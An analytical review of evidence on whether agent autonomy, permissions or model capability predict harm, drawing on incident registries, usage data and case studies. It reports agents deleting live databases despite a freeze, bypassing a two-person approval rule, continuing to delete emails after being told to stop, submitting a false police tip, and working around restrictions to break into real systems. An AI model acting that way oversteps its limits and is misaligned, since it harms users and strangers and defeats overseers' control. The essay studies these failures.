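Autonomy may make a difference even if the adjusted figures suggest otherwise, because adjusting for disclosure class could hide a real effect. How an event became public is closely related to whether it did harm. Researchers usually disclose a flaw before it has harmed anyone, while a failure without an attacker tends to become public because it has harmed someone. Adjusting for disclosure class is therefore close to adjusting for harm itself. If full autonomy did cause more harm, more of the records for fully autonomous systems would be field events, and the adjustment would remove that difference.

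The unadjusted figures have the opposite problem. Researchers may prefer to look for flaws in widely used assistants, which would add many harmless records to that group and lower the share of its records that involve harm, without making assistants any safer. Labelling could have a similar effect, because a demonstration often needs only one action to show a flaw and so may get a low autonomy label even if the product can do far more.

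Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells agent-security products, which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest. This could have influenced which events they looked for and how they labelled them, but it is less likely to explain their cautious reading of the autonomy figures. A second person reviewed every record but could see the existing labels, so the review doesn't measure how often two people would have agreed independently. The registry also relies heavily on a few publishers. Leaving out a single security research site removes 75 of the 336 records and raises the overall harm share from 24% to 31%.

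The registry is more useful for deciding what experiments should cover. Of the 81 records with realised harm, 34 involved no attacker. The fixed plans and data rules that stop prompt injection were not designed for these failures, and most of the experiments test attacks, so they don't measure them.

### How failures differ at high autonomy

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied how agents' failures change with autonomy. They searched two public repositories of AI incidents and kept 695 cases in which a deployed agent failed someone who was using or encountering it. They classed 453 as low autonomy, where a person took part in each contribution the agent made. In the other 242, the agent led the work and the person only delegated it, approved proposals or watched. Two researchers independently classified a fifth of the cases and agreed almost perfectly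 on autonomy level (κ = 0.95).

Wang and colleagues sorted the failures into 12 modes, all of which occurred at both levels. The table covers seven of them. Each percentage, calculated from their counts, is the share of incidents at that level that involved the mode. One incident can involve several modes.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent did more than the user had delegated | 170 (38%) | 91 (38%) |
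| Users couldn't tell where information came from | 184 (41%) | 40 (17%) |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 114 (25%) | 38 (16%) |
| There was no real chance to stop a visible failure | 6 (1%) | 54 (22%) |
| The agent carried old permissions into new activities | 16 (4%) | 28 (12%) |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 22 (5%) | 20 (8%) |
| Users came to depend on the agent | 49 (11%) | 5 (2%) |

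Agents went beyond what users had asked for in the same share of incidents at both levels. The largest increase was in failures that people had no time to stop. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of these differences, because the repositories contain only publicly reported failures. The pattern still fits their argument that autonomy mainly changes what people can do once something goes wrong.

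Part of that argument is that an agent's action can affect people who never used it, whereas a wrong answer in a chat usually first affects the person reading it. One agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing what the booking system would let it do. In another case, a coding agent on the Lovable platform wrote a login check that let in the wrong people, and more than 170 applications went live with the flaw.

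Actions can also be harder to reverse than text. The agent at the gym couldn't restore the stranger's place. While clearing a project's cache, Google's Antigravity agent deleted a user's whole drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. But text can be hard to correct too. After Microsoft Copilot falsely accused a journalist of crimes, the accusation was removed but reappeared after three days.

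The third change is that people have less chance to intervene. A director of alignment at Meta told an OpenClaw agent to stop while it was deleting her emails, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had irreversibly deleted more than 200. A model that only suggested which emails to delete could have made the same mistakes without deleting any emails.

That last comparison changes the agent's permissions and approvals as well as its control over the sequence of steps. Wang and colleagues' measure of autonomy has the same limitation because it measures how much a person took part. An agent that has its plan approved before it starts and one that reports only at the end both count as highly autonomous.

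Wang and colleagues interpret these cases as showing that failures depend more on how people deploy an agent than on the model's competence, but none of the cases allows a comparison of the same model in two deployments. The incidents also span a decade, and the high-autonomy ones mostly come from its later years, when agents were more capable. Some, such as a fatal crash with Tesla's Autopilot, don't involve language models. The finding that no new failure modes appeared at high autonomy is weaker than it sounds, because the categories were derived from mostly low-autonomy incidents.

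### Four incidents compared

Four individual cases can give more detail about what went wrong. In three of them, coding agents caused serious disruption, and in the fourth, a model did something nobody wanted but caused little damage.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database after the company's founder had instructed it to freeze changes. No software enforced the freeze. According to Wang and colleagues, the founder learned of the deletion only after it was complete.

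In December 2025, Amazon gave its coding agent Kiro a bug to fix. The agent had inherited an engineer's elevated access, which let it bypass the rule that two people must sign off on production changes. It deleted the environment to rebuild it, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Wang and colleagues report that this was at least the second such disruption within months, and that Amazon tightened its review requirements only afterwards.

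In 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the company's system used for testing. The agent had access to a token (a digital key) issued for managing web domains, but the token could also delete production data. The agent used it to delete the company's production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds.

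The false police tip came from one of Anthropic's own tests. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was following instructions to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page was a Philadelphia police site about an unsolved murder, with a tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched "the description", although the site gave none, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports.

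The instructions prohibited the model from logging in, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out forms. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police heard about it in October and called the delay unacceptable.

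| Incident | Position | Permissions | Approval | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Chose and ran its own commands | Could delete live data | None for each command | Not named |
| Kiro outage | Chose its own way to fix the bug | An engineer's elevated access | Two-person rule, which it bypassed | Not named |
| Cursor database | Chose its own actions on a staging task | Token that could delete production data and backups | None reported | Claude Opus 4.6 |
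| Police tip | Invented its tasks and carried them out | Live websites, including their forms | None reported | Claude Haiku 4.5 |

#### Would a better model have prevented them?

A better model might have obeyed the freeze in the Replit incident or recognised that an invented witness doesn't belong in a murder inquiry. But the accounts of the Replit and Kiro incidents don't name the model, so readers can't tell from them whether a stronger one was available.

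The Cursor incident is the best evidence that a good model isn't enough to prevent damage, because Opus 4.6 was the safest Claude model in Liu and colleagues' tests of risky skills. A less capable model might have deleted the database sooner or failed to find the token. The record doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 had similar access and did no damage.

Capability could also make some unwanted actions more likely. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the police tip and cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, or evaded limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in the report to persistence, where the model works around a restriction because it can't finish the task as given. Finding workarounds takes some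 skill, so a stronger model could find more unless its training also taught it to stop.

#### Would a lower position have prevented them?

A fixed plan might have helped in the Cursor case. The task concerned the staging environment, so a plan written in advance would presumably not have included deleting production data, and the software would have refused the call. A fixed plan might not have helped with Kiro, because its planner could have included deleting and rebuilding the environment in the original plan. Someone would then have had to review the plan and object to prevent the deletion.

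In the police tip case, the important decision was the choice of task, which the model made itself before any planning. A plan for that task would have included submitting the form. If people had supplied the tasks, it is hard to imagine anyone asking for a false tip. Of the four cases, this one is probably the clearest argument for giving the model less control, but it is about control over the choice of goal, which the five-step ladder doesn't grade separately.

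Narrower permissions could have prevented the damage in all four cases without a change to the model or its place in the control flow. Replit's agent could have had read-only access to live data, and Kiro could have used an account subject to the two-person rule. PocketOS's token could have been limited to domains, and Anthropic's test could have blocked form submissions. After finding these and other unintended actions, Anthropic also restricted permissions by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

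This doesn't prove that permissions predict harm best. Every harmful action needs some permission, so after an accident, people can always name one whose removal would have stopped it. To prevent the accident, the developer would have had to identify that permission beforehand and remove it without blocking the agent's work. That looks feasible for a domain token that can delete backups, but it is harder for a coding agent whose job includes changing databases.

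Approval has similar limits. A person who saw the command to delete a production database would probably have refused it, but the approval rule in Kiro's case failed because the agent had the permissions of someone who could bypass it. All four incidents come from records of failures, so they can't show how many agents with the same position, permissions and model worked safely.

### What the records leave out

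The most important missing figure is the number of agents in use. Among Kumar and colleagues' 336 records, assistants caused realised harm in 7 and fully autonomous systems in 32. With invented numbers of users, those counts could support very different conclusions:

| Assistants in use | Fully autonomous systems in use | Harm per million assistants | Harm per million fully autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|---|
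| 7 million | 32 million | 1 | 1 |
| 10 million | 10 million | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| 70 million | 3.2 million | 0.1 | 10 |

Fully autonomous systems would be no more dangerous in the first row and a hundred times as dangerous in the last. Even these rates would count an agent that runs all day the same as one that runs once a month, so the number of runs or actions would be a better denominator. They would also count a large attack campaign the same as a failure that affected one person, because each has one record in the registry.

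The records also lack much information about each system. Kumar and colleagues included a field for the tools an agent could use, but its value is "unknown" in all 487 records. For 390 records, the sources don't report how the safeguards performed. Wang and colleagues found that neither of their two repositories records how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result.

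An agent product's name often doesn't identify the model it runs. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents, nine of which let customers choose among models from different providers. An incident report that names only such a product leaves the model's capability unknown, and the same product may run a different model a month later. Unless reports identify both the model and its tools, researchers can't compare how well position and capability predict risk while holding permissions constant, however many incidents the repositories collect.

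### Usage data

#### Nearly a million tool calls

Model providers can see what agents do when nothing goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through the company's public API. Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into whole sessions, so it examined each one separately, together with the instructions and conversation that came before it.

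Claude scored every call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. The lowest risk score meant that a mistake would have no consequences, and the highest that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores for each group. Some of the groups at the extremes were:

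| What the agent was doing | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Adding disguised back doors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks on a system's health | 1.1 | 8.0 |

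Most groups of calls had low risk scores, while autonomy varied much more. Few groups scored high on both. This is some evidence against a simple rule that more autonomous agents do riskier things, at least for Claude use in late 2025 and early 2026. The groups in the table can't show the overall relationship, because Anthropic picked them for their extreme scores.

A more basic limitation for comparing position with capability is that the risk scores measure what could happen if an action went wrong and leave out how likely that is. They therefore depend mostly on what the agent can reach, such as chemicals or medical records, whereas a longer loop or a weaker model would be expected to affect the likelihood of a mistake. Autonomy also differs from control-flow position, since a scheduled program that always runs the same health check could score 8 although the model decides very little.

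The study also measures usage without counting harms. The incident registries count harms but not usage, so neither source gives a rate of harm. Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security tests. Because the study sampled individual calls, agents that make many calls in a row, such as coding agents, count more heavily in the results. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

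About 80% of calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as approvals. In 73% of calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way, but this figure is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified a person's involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

People were less involved in harder work, with some role in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of calls for the most complex. An increase in harm on complex tasks could therefore come from the difficulty of the work, the longer sequence of decisions or the reduced supervision. To separate these effects, researchers would need usage data that records all three.

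#### Whether capability leads to more autonomy

Anthropic could follow complete sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work, measured at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds.

Uninterrupted work rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, which is evidence that better models aren't the only reason people give models more control. Anthropic suggests that growing trust, more ambitious tasks and improvements to the product also contributed. The smooth rise doesn't rule out capability as a cause, because users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do.

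People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to supervising the work as it happened. Such supervision may be enough when the risk is a bug in a draft program, but it would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its data in nine seconds.

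#### Thirty agents and their known incidents

The latest edition on the AI Agent Index website, from 2025, covers agents available at the end of that year and grades them from level 1 to level 5 using Feng and colleagues' user roles. Chat agents mostly operate at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5. Business agents are at levels 1 and 2 while people design them and at levels 3 to 5 once they are running.

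Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for 8 of the 30 agents. These were two of the five browser agents (40%), three of the 12 chat agents (25%) and three of the 13 business agents (23%). Browser agents have the highest rate and are also the most autonomous group in normal use. But if only one browser agent had been counted, the group's rate would be 20%, the lowest of the three.

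The index counts products, so it doesn't show how many users or runs they have. It also leaves out simple systems. To be included, an agent had to choose its own tools, reliably make at least three tool calls by itself and have permission to change things on a computer. The index therefore has no routers to compare with the more autonomous agents, and all 30 agents in it have permissions that could cause damage.

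In other respects these products would suit a study of position. Nearly all of them rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so researchers could look for products that give the same model different amounts of control. But the developers publish too little safety information for such a study. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests.

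#### Incidents counted against runs

One set of incidents does have a denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. The instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the open internet. The tests also ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its released models.

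Anthropic found the first three cases in about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests where it thought Claude could have reached the internet. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as serious.

| Transcripts counted | Incidents | Rate |
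|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests with possible internet access, first search | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access, wider search | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts, wider search | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is about 2,500 times the lowest, even though the incidents are almost the same. The wider search included many runs in which the model had no chance to break into anything. The first row gives the most useful kind of figure for comparing positions, because it counts only runs in which the harm was thought possible. An equally good denominator for database deletions would count only runs in which the agent could delete a database.

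The cases also show how much permissions can matter, since the same model could have made the same decisions in a properly isolated test without reaching anyone else's systems. But the cases provide little evidence about the effect of a model's position in the control flow, because the assessment doesn't compare these agents with others that had less control over their steps.

A direct comparison would need a large but feasible amount of data. Suppose one design causes a serious incident once in 100,000 runs and another does so twice. A researcher would need about 2.3 million runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Both sets of runs would need the same models, permissions and approvals. Model providers handle far more runs than that, but at least one, Anthropic, has limited information about how its customers build their agents.

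Outside researchers are starting to get access to usage data. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. To use such data to test whether a model's position in the control flow predicts harm, someone would also have to link the runs to the incidents that followed, and many incidents are first noticed by the customer's company or, like the police tip, by someone who never used the agent.
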